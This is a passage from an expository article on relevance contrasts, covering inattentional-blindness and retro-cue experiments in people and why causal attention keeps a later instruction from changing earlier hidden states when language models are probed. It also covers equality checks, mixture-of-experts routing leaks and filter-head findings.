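# Instruction order and probe position in tests of task relevance in causal language models

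## Relevance manipulations and how a causal language model reads a prompt

A relevance contrast is an experiment that tests how a task affects a language model's processing of the same content. The experimenter gives the model a text, word, list or image under two different instructions and compares its internal states. Some feature of the content matters for the task under only one of the instructions. An instruction here is any part of the prompt that specifies what to do with the content, including a question.

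The design is attractive because it keeps the content identical, which rules out the most obvious explanation for any difference inside the model. The task is then the natural explanation, but not the only possible one, and word order limits what such a comparison can show in a language model. Neuroscientists have used the same design on people for more than a decade, and their reasons for using it explain why one might try it on a language model.

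### Separating a stimulus from the report about it

Researchers who look for the brain activity behind conscious perception often compare trials on which a person sees a stimulus with trials on which the person misses it. To sort the trials, they usually need a report, which the 2026 review *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* defines as any explicit behavioural response that communicates a participant's subjective state. Cohen and colleagues (2024) point out that someone who sees a stimulus and has to report it will probably also hold it in memory and categorise it, which nobody can do with a stimulus they missed. The comparison may therefore overstate how much of the brain conscious perception needs.

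Tsuchiya and colleagues (2015) argued in *No-Report Paradigms* that the demand for reports had for decades biased the search. As an alternative, they discussed experiments in which participants report nothing. In some of these, researchers infer what a person sees from eye reflexes, such as the pupil's response to light.

Another way to separate the two is to keep the stimulus the same and change whether participants need it for their task. Pitts, Martínez and Hillyard (2012), in *Visual Processing of Contour Patterns under Conditions of Inattentional Blindness*, did this using inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something in plain view because their attention is elsewhere. Participants looked at a grid of 20 × 20 short white lines inside a ring of eight red discs while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. About once a second, the lines changed orientation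 for 300 milliseconds (ms). They formed a square on 40% of trials, a diamond on 10%, and another random arrangement on the rest.

The experiment had three phases of 600 stimuli each, and the stimuli were physically the same in all of them. In phase 1, participants watched the ring and pressed a key whenever a disc dimmed. The researchers then asked them whether they had noticed any patterns among the lines. Phase 2 repeated the disc task. In phase 3, participants ignored the ring and looked for diamonds.

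Of the 38 participants, 20 had not noticed the square in phase 1, although it had appeared 240 times. By the end of phase 2 everyone had seen it, since the questions had prompted them to look. Recordings from 32 people were usable. Between 220 and 260 ms after the lines moved, activity at the back of the head differed between squares and random arrangements, whether or not the person was aware of the squares. A second difference, at 300 to 340 ms, appeared only in people who were aware of the squares. Among those who had missed the squares at first, it averaged 0.03 microvolts in phase 1 and 0.43 in phase 2. When the patterns became relevant in phase 3, both differences occurred earlier and the awareness-related one grew. Three more differences, absent in both earlier phases, appeared between 260 and 460 ms.

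Shafto and Pitts (2015) explain that awareness changes between phases 1 and 2 while the squares stay irrelevant. Between phases 2 and 3, relevance changes while people remain aware of the squares. This second comparison is a relevance contrast, and it attributes the late activity to the task. A researcher who had run only phases 1 and 3 could easily have attributed it to awareness. Many researchers similarly once took the P3b, a late brain wave, for a marker of awareness. *Task Relevance Modulates Somatosensory Awareness Depending on Stimulus Intensity*, a 2025 experiment on touch, links the P3b to task relevance instead, because task-irrelevant stimuli produced a P3b about as large as stimuli that participants received passively.

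The relevance contrast also avoids a weakness in the comparison of phases 1 and 2, which relies on people's reports that they noticed nothing. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025) found that people who report noticing nothing can still pick up some features of what they say they missed.

The design still has limits. The phases came in a fixed order, because participants could not forget a question once they had heard it, so phases 2 and 3 also differ in practice and tiredness. And removing the need to respond does not stop people from thinking, which is the core of Block's objection to no-report experiments in *What is wrong with the no-report paradigm and how to fix it*. One participant in the study by Pitts and colleagues remarked during phase 2, "now I can't stop seeing the square!" But the late activity was missing from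 phase 2, so any thinking during that phase was not enough to produce it.

For anyone building such a test, it is useful to know that an object can be relevant to a search without being its target. The squares in phase 3 were never the target, but they mattered because participants had to tell them apart from the diamonds.

### A cue that comes after the stimulus

In phase 3, participants knew what to look for before each stimulus appeared. In *Cueing Attention after the Stimulus Is Gone Can Retrospectively Trigger Conscious Perception*, Sergent, Wyart and colleagues (2013) asked whether attention could still affect conscious perception if it was cued only after the stimulus had disappeared.

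Participants stared at the centre of a screen with an empty ring on either side. A barely visible patch of tilted stripes appeared inside one of the rings for 50 ms. One of the rings also dimmed briefly, which draws attention to that side. According to the summary in Mind Hacks' *a retrospective editing of consciousness* (2013), the dimming came at times ranging from 400 ms before the stripes to 400 ms after them. It was equally likely to occur on the same side as the stripes or the opposite side, so it gave no clue to where they had been. When it occurred on the same side, people were better at detecting the stripes and judging their tilt, and they rated them as more visible, even when the dimming came 400 ms after the stripes.

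Thibault, van den Berg and colleagues (2016), in *Retrospective Attention Gates Discrete Conscious Access to Past Sensory Stimuli*, tested whether a late cue only helped people remember stripes they had already seen. They had 17 people rotate a second patch until it matched the first. People who saw the stripes but remember them poorly make errors that cluster around the true angle, while people who saw nothing guess, and their guesses spread evenly over all angles. The researchers fitted a mixture of these two distributions to estimate how many responses were guesses. Late cues worked overwhelmingly by making guesses rarer, which suggests that people saw stripes they would otherwise have missed. The effect size fell from 2.28 for a cue 100 ms before the stripes to 1.21 for one 100 ms after and 0.63 for one 400 ms after.

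The benefit of late cues has rival explanations. Szaszkó, Stolte and colleagues (2024), in *New Evidence for Retrospectively Cued Perception*, note that when a ring is dimmed, its edges may interfere less with the memory of the stripes. They also suspect that making people wait for a signal before they answer turns a test of perception into a test of memory. When they dropped the signal and used clearly visible stripes, late cues still affected response times but no longer affected accuracy. Late cues improved accuracy again when the targets were harder to see. The time window for the benefit is also uncertain. Rodríguez-San Esteban, Capizzi and colleagues (2026), in *Retro-cue alerting effects on conscious perception across different levels of target visibility*, cite an experiment in which the benefit was clear at 150 ms and weak or absent at 450 ms.

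The likely mechanism is recurrence. Visual signals first travel forward through the brain, reaching the highest sensory areas in roughly 100 ms, and feedback connections then let later areas modify earlier ones. Sergent, Stockart and colleagues (2024), in *Neural correlates of conscious perception can be triggered by retrospective attention*, recorded the brain's magnetic fields while a sound directed attention to one side between 400 and 900 ms after the stripes. The sound caused early visual areas to respond again to stripes that had already gone, and the timing of this second response followed the timing of the sound.

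Words can also act as late cues. Rimsky Robert, Lisi and colleagues (2026), in *Consciously detecting and recognizing a past visual word after its sensory trace is gone*, flashed a written word such as "hedgehog" for at most 48 ms, then covered it with meaningless symbols. About a fifth of a second later, participants heard either a related word ("porcupine") or an unrelated one. The related word made them better at detecting and naming the written word, but no better at telling whether it had been in capitals. The late cue seems to have acted on what remained of the word's meaning after its visual detail had been lost.

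None of these cues changed the participants' task, so the experiments provide evidence about timing but little about relevance. They do support the assumption that an instruction given after the content can still change how a system represents that content. This assumption may not hold for the language models in common use, although it is easy to extend to machines.

### Tokens, hidden states and probes

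A language model first splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates every token's vector, one layer after another. A hidden state is the vector for one token at one layer, so a prompt of 20 tokens in a model with 28 layers has 560 hidden states, each perhaps several thousand numbers long. These models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to give each token, within each layer, a weighted mixture of information from other tokens.

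In a causal language model the exchange runs one way. Each token draws information only from itself and from earlier tokens, a rule known as causal attention. (The word "causal" refers to the order of the text and has nothing to do with reasoning about causes.) If *h*(*t*, *l*) stands for the hidden state of token number *t* at layer *l*, then

*h*(*t*, *l*) = *F*( *h*(1, *l* − 1), *h*(2, *l* − 1), …, *h*(*t*, *l* − 1) ),

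where *F* is the computation that layer *l* performs. The list in the brackets stops at *t*, so within a single run an instruction that comes later cannot alter the hidden states of earlier tokens. It can still affect what later tokens take from them. In that respect a transformer resembles a person who consults a written note: the reader can look for something new in it, but the note stays as it was.

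The model produces text by converting the last token's hidden state at the final layer into a probability for every possible next token. The last token of the prompt is therefore the answer position, where the model predicts the first word of the answer.

To find out what a hidden state contains before the model turns it into words, researchers usually train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some feature from the hidden state. They collect hidden states from many prompts with known labels, fit the probe to some of them and test it on the rest, leaving the language model unchanged. The most common version, the linear probe, multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability.

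Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, show that a probe can recover correct answers that a model fails to give. They asked eight models yes/no questions about imaginary worlds that contradict common sense, such as one where smoking prevents lung cancer. The models answered 35% to 53% of the 80 questions correctly. A linear probe on the hidden state at the answer position recovered the right answer at least 96.9% of the time in every model. A control probe trained on shuffled labels did much worse, so the result is not merely due to the classifier's capacity to memorise.

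A probe can read a feature that the model does not rely on, so researchers have to intervene to test for reliance. In activation patching, they replace hidden states in one run with those from another and measure how the output changes. Ding and Zhang took 42 questions that one of the models got wrong and swapped in the answer-position state from a matching common-sense question. The model then got 57% of them right. Shifting the state along the single direction they had identified made almost no difference.

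The answer position is also where a language model's processing comes closest to preparing a report. If two instructions call for different answers, the hidden states there can differ simply because the next words will differ. This makes it hard to tell whether the task changed how the model processed the content, which is much the same difficulty the neuroscientists faced.

### One list under two instructions

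For example, the content might be the list "cherry, knife, pants, ambulance" and the instruction either "find the fruit" or "find the vehicle". Whether an item is a fruit matters only under the first instruction. "Cherry" is the answer under the first instruction and an item to reject under the second, and "ambulance" is the reverse. "Knife" and "pants" are wrong under both, but the model still has to tell them apart from the target, as participants did with the squares in the third phase of the human experiment.

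The instruction can come before the list or after it. These two orders, instruction-first and instruction-last, divide the prompt differently:

| Order | Before the content | Within the content | After the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-first | Find the fruit. | cherry, knife, pants, ambulance | Answer: |
| Instruction-last | Here is a list. | cherry, knife, pants, ambulance | Find the fruit. Answer: |

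For the other condition, the experimenter replaces "fruit" with "vehicle" and changes nothing else. The closing "Answer:" keeps the answer position outside the list. Without it, the last token of "ambulance" in the instruction-first prompt would be both part of the content and the position from which the model answers.

A person could do the task in either order, and on hearing "find the fruit" at the end could go back over the list in memory. A causal language model can also answer in either order, but its hidden states for the word "cherry" can draw only on the prompt up to that word, so they can reflect the instruction only when it comes first. A probe could take its input from any of the three zones, and a difference between the fruit and vehicle conditions would mean something different in each. Whether such a difference is evidence that relevance changed how the model processed the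 list therefore depends on where the instruction is and which token the experimenter probes.

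## Checking that earlier tokens cannot reflect a later instruction

In the instruction-last version of the fruit and vehicle prompts, the list tokens should have the same hidden states in both conditions because attention is causal. Anyone with access to those states can check this in a few minutes. The check is worthwhile because software can rearrange a prompt without warning, and some language models do not use causal attention throughout.

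### Proof by induction over layers

Induction over layers shows that *h*(*t*, *l*), the hidden state of token *t* at layer *l*, depends only on tokens 1 to *t* of the prompt. Information from a later instruction therefore cannot reach the earlier content tokens, even indirectly, with one layer moving it to a token in between and the next layer moving it on.

The claim holds at layer 0, before any attention, because the vector for a token depends only on that token and its position. Suppose it also holds at layer *l* − 1. The model computes *h*(*t*, *l*) using only the states of tokens 1 to *t* at layer *l* − 1. By assumption, each of those states depends only on its own token and earlier ones, so *h*(*t*, *l*) depends only on tokens 1 to *t*. The same argument applies to each later layer. The other operations in a layer, such as normalisation and the feed-forward network, act on each token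 separately, so they cannot add information from other tokens.

Yang (2026), in *Post-Boundary Bridge*, proves a more general version that works for any attention pattern. Let *A*(*t*, *l*) be the set of tokens that token *t* may attend to in layer *l*, and let *R*(*t*, *l*) be the set of prompt tokens that can influence its state there. Then

*R*(*t*, 0) = {*t*}, and *R*(*t*, *l*) = *R*(*t*, *l* − 1) together with *R*(*s*, *l* − 1) for every *s* in *A*(*t*, *l*).

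If two prompts agree on every token in *R*(*t*, *l*), the model produces the same state at *t* for both, provided the two runs share the same weights, the same attention pattern and any random numbers the model uses. A trained model may ignore some tokens in *R*(*t*, *l*), but training cannot make the state depend on tokens outside it. Under causal attention, *A*(*t*, *l*) never contains a token after *t*, so *R*(*t*, *l*) never does either.

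Yang also tested a barrier of this kind in a trained model with 205 million parameters. The model could attend only within fixed blocks of 128 tokens, and it had to pick whichever of four candidate tokens had appeared earlier in the text. On 1,280 groups of prompts in which that earlier token lay in a different block, the model scored exactly 25%, which is chance. Supplying the right token instead of a wrong one raised the log-probability of the correct answer by less than 10⁻⁸.

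The argument applies to any model that reads strictly from left to right, including state-space models such as Mamba, which carry a running summary of the text instead of using attention. It also holds for the transformer described in *InfuseLoop* (2026), which passes each token through the same layers several times and mixes in states from other positions along the way. A proof by induction over both processing cycles and layers shows that each state still depends only on the tokens read so far.

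### A toy example

Suppose a model has one layer with a single attention head and represents each token by one number. Each token gives equal weight to itself and every earlier token, so its new value is the average of their values. The example leaves out the residual connection, which in a real model adds a token's previous vector back to the result. The content is two tokens with values 1 and 3. The instruction is one token, with a value of 5 in one condition and −5 in the other.

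| Order | Instruction value | First content token | Second content token | Instruction token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-last | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Instruction-last | −5 | 1 | 2 | −1/3 |
| Instruction-first | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Instruction-first | −5 | −2 | −1/3 | −5 |

With the instruction last, the second content token averages 1 and 3, which gives 2 in both conditions. Only the instruction token differs, because its average includes the instruction's own number. It becomes (1 + 3 + 5)/3 = 3 in one condition and (1 + 3 − 5)/3 = −1/3 in the other. After a second layer of the same kind, the second content token would be 1.5 in both conditions, and the instruction token would be 2 in the first and 8/9 in the second.

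When the instruction comes first, both averages include it. The first content token's state becomes (5 + 1)/2 = 3 or (−5 + 1)/2 = −2, and the second's becomes 3 or −1/3. The content states now differ depending on the instruction, but nothing in this model represents relevance. Any other change to the first number would also have shifted them.

The last token of the prompt averages the same three numbers in both orders, so its final value is 3 or −1/3. A probe at that position would detect a difference between the conditions wherever the instruction was placed.

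### Consequences for probes and other measurements

The same result has an information-theoretic form, which Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, state in an appendix to a study of multiple-choice prompts. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If *H* stands for the content's hidden states, *J* for an instruction that comes later, and *C* for the content together with anything before it, then

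*I*(*H*; *J* | *C*) = 0.

Once *C* is fixed, *H* can take only one value, so no uncertainty remains for the instruction to reduce.

The condition "given *C*" matters because the content can reveal which instruction follows. If an experimenter used "find the fruit" mostly with lists of food and "find the vehicle" mostly with lists of machines, a classifier could guess the instruction from the content states. Pairing every list with both instructions removes this problem. The content states may also encode predictions about the task to come, but these are computed from the same words whichever instruction follows, so they are the same too.

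Several things follow for an instruction-last contrast:

- Every content token has the same keys and values in both conditions. These are the vectors through which later tokens draw on it: the key affects how much attention the token receives, and the value is the information it passes on.
- A probe on the content tokens receives identical inputs, so it makes identical predictions and has identical accuracy. This holds for any probe, however complex. A classifier trained to identify the instruction from those states cannot beat chance.
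- Swapping the content states of one condition into the other by activation patching leaves the output unchanged.
- The contrast is zero at every layer, whatever the model's size or training.

A result of zero here does not show whether the model takes relevance into account, because a model that solves the task perfectly and one that ignores the instruction would both produce it.

When two requests begin with the same text, the major open-source serving programs by default reuse the keys and values they have already computed for that text, as *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) describes. This reuse would not work if the end of a request could change the states at its beginning.

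Some measurements that seem to concern the content can still differ between conditions. How much the answer position attends to "cherry" depends partly on that position's own state, which does reflect the instruction. Gradient-based attribution, which estimates how strongly each input token affects the output, works backwards from the answer, so it can also change with the instruction. These differences show that later tokens use the content differently, but not that the model encoded it differently.

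### Running the equality check

Before any analysis, an experimenter can test the constraint directly on the model and prompts in question:

1. Build both prompts exactly as the model will receive them and convert them to token numbers. Confirm that the numbers agree from the start of the prompt to the end of the content.
2. Run each prompt on its own, without padding. Turn off prefix reuse and dropout, the random disabling of parts of a network during training. Save the hidden states at every layer.
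3. For each content token and layer, compute ‖*h*₁ − *h*₂‖ / ‖*h*₁‖, the size of the difference between conditions relative to the size of the state. Note the largest value.
4. Compute the same ratio at the answer position, where the difference should be clear. If it is zero there as well, the code has probably compared a run with itself.
5. Run the prompt once more, cut off at the end of the content, and compare those states with the others. This catches cases in which both instructions alter the content by the same amount.

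Prefix reuse has to be off because the software would otherwise process the second prompt with keys and values stored from the first. The two conditions would then agree because they shared those stored values, and the check would not test the model.

Published prompt sets sometimes include a suitable pair. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) probed what models store about the letters of a word in *Character Information in Language Models*. One of their prompts is 'The word "cat" has this many letters.' Another, which sets no task, is 'The word "cat" appears in this sentence.' The two are identical up to the closing quotation mark, so the hidden states for "cat" should match at every layer, even though only the first prompt makes the word's length relevant.

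If the states differ by more than numerical noise, either there is a bug or the model does not obey the constraint. It is better to check for bugs first, and three kinds are easy to introduce.

**Padding.** To process prompts of different lengths together, software adds meaningless padding tokens to the left or right of the shorter ones. Padding on the right doesn't affect the content tokens, because causal attention excludes it. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) makes this point and shows that padding visible to a token can change that token's output. In the toy example, one visible padding token with value 0 on the left would change the second content token's output from 2 to 4/3. The amount of left padding depends on the length of the whole prompt, including the instruction, so a longer instruction in one condition could produce a spurious difference between conditions. Software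 normally hides padding with an attention mask, which the experimenter must pass to the model.

Padding can also make the code read the wrong token. In *A Symmetry-Matching Approach to Blind-Spot Reduction in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), code that always read the same position in the sequence worked for some models but read padding in Gemma, which pads on the left. The result looked like a structural property of Gemma's hidden states, but it disappeared once the analysis used the attention mask to find the true last token.

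**Merged tokens.** A tokenizer splits the text before the model processes any of it, so characters after the content can change how the content's final characters are split. For instance, if the content ends in a line break and one of the instructions begins with a line break, the tokenizer may combine the two line breaks into a single token. The conditions then no longer contain the same content tokens, and the proof does not apply. Using the same separator in both conditions usually solves this. The safest way to find the content in the prompt is to use the character positions that many tokenizers report for each token. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (Marques, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) recommends this over searching for the word's tokens, because some tokenizers split the same word differently at the start of a text and in the middle.

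Software uses a chat template to convert a list of messages into the format a conversational model was trained on. The template normally puts the system message, which sets general rules for the conversation, at the front. If the experimenter supplies the instruction as a system message, it will then come first in the prompt even if the code appears to put it last. Some templates also insert the current date near the beginning, so two conditions run on different days can differ before the content starts. Experimenters can detect both problems by converting the final token numbers back into text and reading it.

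### How much numerical difference to expect

The proof treats arithmetic as exact, but computers round. In 16-bit floating point, for example, (2048 + 1) + 1 gives 2048, because the format cannot represent 2049 and rounds it down each time. Adding the ones first gives 2048 + (1 + 1) = 2050. Attention involves long sums, and the order in which a graphics processor adds the terms can depend on the size of the computation. Content states that are mathematically equal may therefore differ slightly between two prompts of different lengths.

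*God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) distinguishes three sources of such variation. Results can vary between identical runs, although the operations responsible are uncommon when modern language models process text. Results can also change with the hardware or software, and with the batch (the other prompts that the machine processes at the same time). Willison (2025) quotes a post in which the company Thinking Machines Lab identifies changing batch sizes as the main reason online language models give inconsistent answers.

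An experimenter who controls the machine can remove most of this variation. *Same Request, Different Answer* sent requests one at a time with prefix reuse off, and repeated runs matched in every token and log-probability across all ten configurations tested. With reuse on, results differed from full recomputation. For one 7-billion-parameter model, they differed on 37.4% of multi-step tasks with 16-bit weights and 82.5% after compression to 4 bits.

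When the batch has to vary, serving programs such as SGLang and vLLM offer operations that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, although *LLM-42* (2026) reports that these are substantially slower. Some other settings matter more than batch size. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that numerical precision and compression format matter most, followed by the attention software and the type of hardware, so all four should stay the same across conditions.

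Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, compared generation with stored keys and values against full recomputation in three models at 16-bit precision. The average relative error was about 0.036% and did not grow with the length of the text. At 32-bit precision, the divergence fell by more than eight orders of magnitude and the two methods produced the same tokens.

Their comparison differs from the equality check, so 0.036% is only a rough guide, but repeating the check at 32-bit precision is still useful. If a difference between content states almost disappears at 32 bits, rounding probably caused it. If it stays the same size, either the instruction is somehow affecting the content states or the two prompts were not identical up to that point.

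Small rounding differences can still be systematic. Chodavarapu and Xu found the same differences on every run. If "find the vehicle" is always one token longer than "find the fruit", the processor might add numbers in a different order in each condition, leaving a small but consistent difference in the content states that a sensitive classifier could in principle detect. Using instructions with the same number of tokens reduces the risk. A simpler solution is to compute the content states once, from a prompt that stops at the end of the content, and use them for both conditions.

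### Models in which a later instruction can reach the content

If the check fails and the prompts are correct, later tokens may be able to influence earlier ones in the model. One can use the general form of the proof to work out from the model's attention pattern which tokens can influence which others.

The clearest exception is bidirectional encoders such as BERT, which people mostly use to analyse text and which let each token attend to the entire input. In the toy example, every token would average all three numbers and end at 3 or −1/3 in either order. Marques and colleagues, who built their toolkit for both encoders and causal models, warn that a word early in a sentence has less context available in a causal model. A weaker effect of context there does not by itself mean the model is less sensitive to context. Models that pair an encoder with a separate text generator, such as T5,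 behave like BERT wherever the encoder reads the whole prompt.

Other models combine causal and unrestricted attention. Some let all the prompt tokens attend to one another and use causal attention only for the answer. Some models that accept images use unrestricted attention only among the image tokens. *InterCMDM* (2026), which describes a system for generating human movement, proves that when attention is unrestricted within blocks and causal between them, a token's state depends only on its own block and earlier ones. A later instruction can therefore affect the content only if the two share a block. For example, a text instruction after an image can affect the image tokens if the block covers the whole prompt, but not if it contains only the image tokens.

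Diffusion language models produce text by starting from masked positions and filling them in over several steps. Many of them let tokens attend in both directions, so an earlier token's hidden state can reflect later tokens. To make such a model imitate a causal transformer, the proof in *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) has to add an extra layer that discards what earlier symbols have picked up from later ones. But a diffusion model can also be causal. *Auto-Regressive Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) describes one built entirely from causal layers and proves that stacking them keeps the whole network causal.

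Mixture-of-experts models need a separate check because information can leak through their routing, even when attention is causal. Each of their layers contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. In most such models, the router chooses a token's experts from that token's own state. *Improving MoE Compute Efficiency by Composing Weight and Data Sparsity* (2026) notes that this method, called token-choice routing, preserves the constraint that earlier tokens cannot depend on later ones.

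In expert-choice routing, each expert instead takes the tokens with the highest scores, up to a fixed number. Suppose an expert can take two tokens, and the two content tokens score 0.6 and 0.4. If a later instruction token scores 0.3, the expert still processes both content tokens. If the instruction token scores 0.5, the expert processes it in place of the second content token, whose hidden state then changes even though attention is fully causal. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling*, conclude that this routing violates causality. Choosing tokens from a whole batch of texts at once does not fully solve the problem, because a token's route then depends on the other texts in the batch.

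The leak can be large. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) calculates that routing could carry more than 50 bits per token in a model with nine expert layers where each token uses an average of 2 of 16 experts. When the researchers trained a model with 2 billion parameters and let experts choose among only 512 tokens at a time, its prediction error dropped abnormally. Shuffling the tokens before the choice removed the drop, which suggests that the model had learned to use information about upcoming text.

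A relevance contrast depends on the routing used during the experiment, which may differ from the routing used in training. Sun and colleagues show that a model trained with expert choice can later run with a fixed score threshold for each expert. Each token's routing then depends only on its own scores, so earlier tokens again cannot reflect a later instruction. In *Lory* (2024), the model routes text using only earlier segments during training, but in use it makes one routing decision per layer from the average over the whole prompt. If the model also applies that decision to the prompt's own tokens, a later instruction can alter the content states.

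Token-choice models can have a similar problem if each expert drops tokens beyond a maximum capacity. A later instruction can then displace the content if the software gives priority to tokens with high scores, but not if it gives priority to earlier tokens of the same prompt. Even without a capacity limit, when two experts score almost equally, a tiny rounding difference can send a token to a different expert, and the resulting jump in the token's hidden state may look like a real leak. Repeating the check at 32-bit precision should make such jumps much rarer.

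The last exception arises because Yang's proof assumes that a token's positional information is fixed. Some methods for handling long texts adjust this information according to the total length of the prompt, often only above a certain length. Adding an instruction at the end can then change the content states without any attention to the instruction. If both instructions have the same number of tokens, the change is the same in both conditions, so the contrast stays at zero. Only the comparison with the shortened prompt in step 5 would reveal the change.

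## Choosing whether the instruction comes before or after the content

The order of a prompt determines where the model's hidden states can depend on relevance. When the instruction comes last, the content's hidden states are the same whether or not the content is relevant, so any effect has to arise in the tokens that follow. When the instruction comes first, the hidden states at each item can also encode whether that item is relevant, and experiments on lists suggest that they do. The two orders may therefore test different mechanisms even when the model gives the same answers.

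### Two ways to find the fruit

Each layer of a transformer contains many attention heads, which move information between tokens side by side. Within a head, every token has a query as well as a key and a value. The head compares a token's query with the keys of the tokens before it to set how much attention each one receives. Leaving out a scaling constant and the adjustment for position, the attention that token *t* gives to token *i* is

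*a*(*t*, *i*) = exp( *q*(*t*) · *k*(*i*) ) / Σ exp( *q*(*t*) · *k*(*j*) ),

where the sum runs over all tokens *j* from 1 to *t*, and the dot means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. With the instruction last, every key *k*(*i*) in the content is fixed, so relevance can redirect attention to the content only through the query. With the instruction first, both can change.

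Take the list "cherry, knife, pants, ambulance" and a single head at the answer position. Suppose that keys have three entries, for "fruit", "vehicle" and "matches the instruction". "Knife" and "pants" have zeros throughout. The head could find the right item in two ways:

| Method | Instruction | Key of "cherry" | Key of "ambulance" | Query at the answer position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On demand | Find the fruit | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (4, 0, 0) |
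| On demand | Find the vehicle | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 4, 0) |
| Match flag | Find the fruit | (1, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 4) |
| Match flag | Find the vehicle | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 4) |

In every row the correct item scores 4 and the other three score 0, so the correct item gets e⁴/(e⁴ + 3), or about 95%, of the attention on the list. Neither the answer nor the attention pattern shows which method the model used.

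Interventions can distinguish filtering on demand from relying on flags. If an experimenter replaces the "find the vehicle" query with the "find the fruit" query, a head that filters on demand switches from "ambulance" to "cherry". A head that relies on flags does not switch, because its query is the same for both tasks. Moving the flag to another item changes which item this head selects, but does not affect a head that filters on demand. Only filtering on demand is possible when the instruction comes last, while both methods are possible when it comes first. In that case, causal attention does not determine which one a model uses.

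### Moving a query from one prompt to another

Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR conference, carried out both interventions. They worked mainly with Llama-70B, an 80-layer model. Their standard prompt listed some options, then gave an instruction such as "Find the fruit in the options presented above" and ended with "Answer:". The first intervention went as follows:

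1. Run the model on a source prompt, such as one that asks for the fruit, and save the queries at the end of the prompt.
2. Run it on a destination prompt that has a different list and asks for, say, the vehicle. This list also contains a fruit.
3. Repeat the second run with the saved queries in place of the original ones, in selected heads only.
4. Check whether the model now ranks the fruit above every other item in the second list.

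The causality score is the share of prompt pairs for which it does. Patching one head at a time had too little effect, partly because other heads compensated, so the researchers trained an on/off switch for every head on 1,024 examples, with a penalty for each head switched on. This left 79 heads, which they named filter heads. These make up under 2% of the total and are mostly in the middle layers.

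On 512 test examples, the score for object categories was 0.863, while the same number of randomly chosen heads scored zero. Heads found with object categories also worked for people's professions (0.836), and less well for the countries of landmarks (0.576) and people's nationalities (0.504). The score for rhyming words was only 0.041, so these heads seem to select by meaning rather than sound.

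A query taken from a "find the fruit" prompt might contain the answer, such as "plum", instead of the criterion. To rule this out, the researchers used source lists with no fruit in them, and the score was still 0.80. To test whether the model needs these heads, they blocked the 79 heads from moving information from the list to the last token. Accuracy fell to 22.5% on prompts the model had previously answered correctly, compared with 99.6% when they blocked random heads. Counting items and checking whether a category was present depended much less on the filter heads found for those tasks, with accuracies of 89.8% and 98.6% after blocking. The model therefore does not rely on this mechanism for every question about a list.

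All these results come from instruction-last prompts. When the instruction came first in both the source and the destination, the causality score dropped to near zero, although the model's accuracy was 99.32% in either order. Sen Sharma and colleagues found the same drop in Gemma-27B, for which they report all four combinations:

| Source of the query | Into an instruction-last prompt | Into an instruction-first prompt |
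|---|---|---|
| Instruction-last prompt | 0.824 | 0.412 |
| Instruction-first prompt | 0.190 | 0.055 |

The drop in the table appears to have two causes. The destination prompts in the first column have the same format, so the fall from 0.824 to 0.190 must come from the query, which apparently carries a weaker version of the criterion when the instruction comes first. The source is the same across the first row, yet the score still halves, so something else in the instruction-first prompt must be favouring the original answer.

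### Planting a flag on the wrong item

A match flag in the item's own hidden states would explain this. As a first test, Sen Sharma and colleagues replaced the hidden states of every item, at all layers, with states for the same word taken from a neutral text. Accuracy fell to 46.09% with the instruction first, but only to 96.06% with the instruction last. The replacement removes everything the preceding text had added to the item's states, including effects unrelated to relevance. But the small loss with the instruction last shows that using states from another text does not by itself disrupt the model.

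Their second test put a flag on an item that neither the source nor the destination instruction called for. Applied to the list "cherry, knife, pants, ambulance", with "find the vehicle" as the destination prompt, it works like this:

1. Take the states for "pants" from a run with the instruction "find the clothing", in which "pants" was the match.
2. Take the states for each other item from a run in which that item was not the match.
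3. Take the states of the last two tokens, at one layer, from a "find the fruit" run on the same list.

The prompt still asks for a vehicle, but the end of the prompt now carries information from a request for fruit. Only "pants" should have a flag. With the instruction first, the model consistently chose the flagged item when the step 3 patch was in the early to middle layers. In late layers, that patch copies the finished decision from the source run.

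When the instruction came last, swapping the states for "pants" made almost no difference. Causal attention guarantees this, because those states can't depend on a later instruction, so the swap replaces them with identical ones. The result confirms that the code works but adds no evidence about how the model selects an item. The neutral-text test is more informative for this order, because its replacement states could differ from the originals.

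The instruction-first result is strong evidence that the items' hidden states carry some mark and that the model relies on it. Because the researchers moved whole hidden states, the result does not show what form the mark takes, or whether it is a single direction that a linear probe could find.

The flag does not fully replace filtering on demand. When the researchers patched queries from instruction-first prompts into instruction-last prompts, Llama-70B had a causality score of 0.398. The end of an instruction-first prompt therefore still carries a usable version of the criterion, and the model uses both methods in parallel, though the flag usually dominates. A difference between conditions at the answer position of an instruction-first prompt could come from either method.

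These findings come from four models in two families, Llama and Gemma, and other models may divide the processing differently. The prompts were also fairly uniform, and the researchers checked only the first token of each answer.

### Shared heads in multiple-choice questions

The LessWrong forum post *"Correct Answer Features" Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities* seems to reach the opposite conclusion. A correct-answer feature is a proposed direction in a model's hidden states, usually at the last token of each option, that indicates how correct the option is. It would be the multiple-choice version of a match flag.

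The post gives two arguments against the idea that models answer mainly by scoring each option as they read it. First, a model cannot score some options at that point. If the question asks which hand wins at rock-paper-scissors, whether the first option is correct depends on the second. Second, when the question comes last, the model cannot score any option as it reads it, yet some models still answer well.

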